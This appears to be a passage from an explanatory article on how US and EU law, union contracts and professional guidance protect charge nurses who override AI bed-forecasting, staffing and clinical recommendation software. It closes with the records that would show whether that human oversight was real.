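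Even if the bill had passed, it might not have protected many charge nurses. Its ban on retaliation covered workers "providing direct patient care", which may exclude a charge nurse who has no patients of her own.

Another new California law offers her some protection. Senate Bill 947, which Governor Newsom signed (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*), prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone and, if they rely primarily on its output, requires a human to corroborate it (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). A hospital therefore can't fire a charge nurse just because software gives her a poor score for frequent overrides, but her manager could still look at the score, agree with it and fire her.

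Other states have done little about liability. By mid-2026, legislators had introduced about 20 bills on liability for AI tools and passed none, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). One narrow exception is a Rhode Island law on mental health care, which relieves licensed professionals of responsibility for designs, algorithms and outputs that the vendor controls (Nixon Peabody, *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare*, 2026). Because the law is limited to mental health care, it does not protect a charge nurse on a surgical ward.

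The *Right to Override Act*, which U.S. Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would give health professionals nationwide a right to override algorithmic recommendations. It has not become law.

### American law on the software

Federal device law largely does not cover operational software. Since 2016, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded software for the "administrative support of a health care facility" from its definition of a medical device, including software for appointment schedules, business analytics and admissions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore generally cannot require the maker of a bed forecast to show that the forecast works, as it can with the maker of a sepsis alert.

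A federal rule bars hospitals that receive federal funds from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools", whether or not the tools are medical devices. Since May 2025, these hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use these characteristics and to reduce the risk of discrimination. But the rule covers only tools that support clinical decisions, and the health department's explanation lists patient scheduling and staffing among the uses that fall outside it.

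The boundary is hard to draw in practice. A staffing tool that sends fewer nurses to a ward affects the care of everyone on it, and if most of the patients there are older or disabled, any harm falls mainly on them. The hospital still has a general duty not to discriminate, but the specific duty to examine the tool in advance does not apply.

California's new law on professional judgment makes a similar distinction. Reed Smith quotes a definition that covers AI systems that aid clinical decisions on "timing of care, diagnosis, or treatment" and excludes appointment management that needs no licence. A discharge prediction could well concern the timing of care, but a staff roster probably doesn't.

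Colorado's revised AI law exempts most uses of AI by hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health-privacy law, but not its use in employment decisions, according to Manatt Health. Assigning someone to a Sunday shift is less clearly an employment decision than firing them is.

The proposal that best fits operational software is the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* (2026), filed in February. The bill would prohibit decisions on staffing, triage, admission, discharge or transfer that rely solely on AI. It would also give nurses access to the data and main factors behind a recommendation used in direct patient care. It isn't among the enacted laws that Manatt Health had counted by mid-2026. Even a strict ban on relying solely on AI may achieve little if a hurried click to accept a recommendation counts as a human decision.

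### European law

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems according to their use, and some staffing software falls into its *high-risk* category. The category includes systems that allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, and systems that triage emergency patients. AI that is part of a medical device is usually high-risk too, if an outside body has to assess the device.

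Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to overreliance, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell affected workers about the system before introducing it at work, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

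These duties come close to the override authority that a charge nurse needs, though the Act doesn't specify how much time she must have to use it. The duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but under amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026, they start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices.

The wording is also unclear about some staffing tools. Software that gives difficult patients to the nurses who worked fastest last month clearly uses individual behaviour, while software that fills shifts only by availability probably doesn't. Software that uses a list of qualifications is harder to classify.

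### Which tools fall between the rules?

The table applies these texts to five kinds of software. Courts and regulators have decided few such cases, so most entries are interpretations.

| Software | US device law | US discrimination rule for tools | California's AB 1979, from 2027 | High-risk under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Often a device | Applies | Applies | Usually, as a medical device |
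| Discharge forecast for one patient | Probably excluded | Applies if it informs care | Probably applies | Probably not |
| Forecast of free beds | Excluded | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply | Not on the list |
| Nurse-patient assignment | Probably excluded | Unclear | Unclear | If it uses nurses' behaviour or traits |
| Shift scheduling | Excluded | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply | If it uses nurses' behaviour or traits |

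A forecast of free beds falls outside all four, even though an inaccurate one can leave emergency patients waiting for hours. Excluding it may be reasonable when the software only displays a number. The exclusion is harder to justify when the same software sends out tasks unless someone objects, because the rules depend mainly on the software's purpose and much less on how much it does by itself.

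General law still applies to these tools. A patient can sue for negligence whatever software a hospital uses, and California's minimum nurse-to-patient ratios hold even if an optimiser recommends fewer nurses. But these laws mostly help after something has gone wrong, and a patient who sues would have to show that a staffing decision caused the injury.

### Union contracts

Nurses have also sought protection through their contracts. IBJ reports that National Nurses United has helped organise more than 20 demonstrations for a say in how hospitals use AI and for protection from discipline when nurses disregard automated advice.

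At UC Davis Health in California, the contract let the union request a formal discussion before the hospital introduced a new device. Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse who criticised her unit's sepsis warnings, used this right when the hospital planned to put a wearable monitor on patients. She told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers about how quickly nurses should respond to its alerts. The hospital still piloted the device for about a year, then dropped it, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

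A 41-day strike in New York City that began in January 2026 led to a three-year contract with safeguards against AI. The first public dispute over those safeguards came within months. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports that Montefiore Medical Center laid off 12 nurses who reviewed patients' records to show insurers that care was necessary. The union blamed new AI-powered software and said the layoffs violated the contract. Montefiore called the union's claims inaccurate and misleading, and described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork.

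The dispute is about jobs rather than overrides, but whether software counts as "nonclinical" could matter just as much to a charge nurse. If a contract protects nurses only when they disagree with clinical AI, a hospital could argue that it doesn't cover disagreements with bed and staffing software. A clause that named staffing, assignments, transfers and discharges would weaken that argument.

Some charge nurses can't count on a union, because American labour law excludes supervisors from its protections. In its 2006 Oakwood Healthcare decision, the National Labor Relations Board found that the hospital's permanent charge nurses were supervisors because they used independent judgment to assign nurses to patients. It did not find that nurses who took the role in rotation were supervisors. A charge nurse with real control over assignments may therefore have less legal protection when she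 uses that control.

### Professional guidance

Professional bodies agree that nurses should keep using their own judgment, but they give little practical advice on overrides. The American Academy of Nursing says that clinicians have a right to know when and how AI is used in care. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals report AI safety events confidentially so that others can learn from them. Neither document gives charge nurses a procedure for refusing a staffing proposal.

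In *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 sources and called for clear escalation pathways and monitoring of AI-related safety events. They also drafted a seven-part guide to help bedside nurses question AI recommendations. When 31 professionals rated its relevance, the average score was 0.78, below the 0.90 standard the team had set. Alqaisi and colleagues say the guide needs more testing.

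For now, a hospital could adopt a rule for cases like Hart's. If a nurse gives a specific reason why a recommended action may harm a patient, staff pause the action until someone with the authority to decide has reviewed it. That person is a physician for fluids and might be the house supervisor for a staffing proposal. The rule should include a time limit, since delay can also harm a patient with sepsis. The rule would also have protected the charge nurse in Nevada, who could have passed on the objection without appearing to ignore the protocol.

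### What records would show that oversight was real?

After an incident, a hospital may be able to produce a log showing that a charge nurse accepted the recommendation at 18:04, but the log doesn't show whether she had any real chance to refuse.

Investigators would first need to see what the charge nurse saw. The hospital should keep the recommendation as it appeared on her screen, the data behind it and the software version, because later entries can overwrite the original data. If the screen wrongly listed a nurse as trained for intensive care, the charge nurse may have made a sensible decision given the information she had.

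They would also need to know what else she was doing. Phone logs, other alerts and staffing at that hour can show whether she had two minutes to think or was handling an emergency. Access settings and written policies would show whether she could change the proposal herself. If she needed approval, call records should show how long it took to reach someone.

When a charge nurse overrides a recommendation, the most useful record is a short reason written at the time, with a note of whom she told. A reason written a week later, after a patient has come to harm, is much weaker evidence. The record should also show what the hospital did next. If she reported at 18:04 that she couldn't spare a nurse and nobody looked for another one until 21:00, she wasn't responsible for most of the delay.

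A single case can't show whether refusal was a realistic option, so investigators should look at earlier decisions too. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong and staff catch half of the wrong ones. The chance that they would override none of 200 recommendations is

0.975²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

A log with 200 acceptances and no overrides could mean that the software is unusually good, that staff aren't checking its recommendations, or that they don't feel free to refuse them. If most acceptances came within two seconds of the message, staff may not be checking even if the software is good. Interviews and personnel records could help show whether staff feel free to refuse, particularly if the last person to override a recommendation received a warning for it.

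These records can also harm the people they are meant to protect. The Right to Override Act defines "override data" to include audit data and data about individual professionals, which a manager could use to rank nurses by how often they follow recommendations. A hospital could limit that risk by letting safety investigators see individual records while managers normally see only unit totals. Charge nurses should be able to see their own records, because they may need them to show that they objected.
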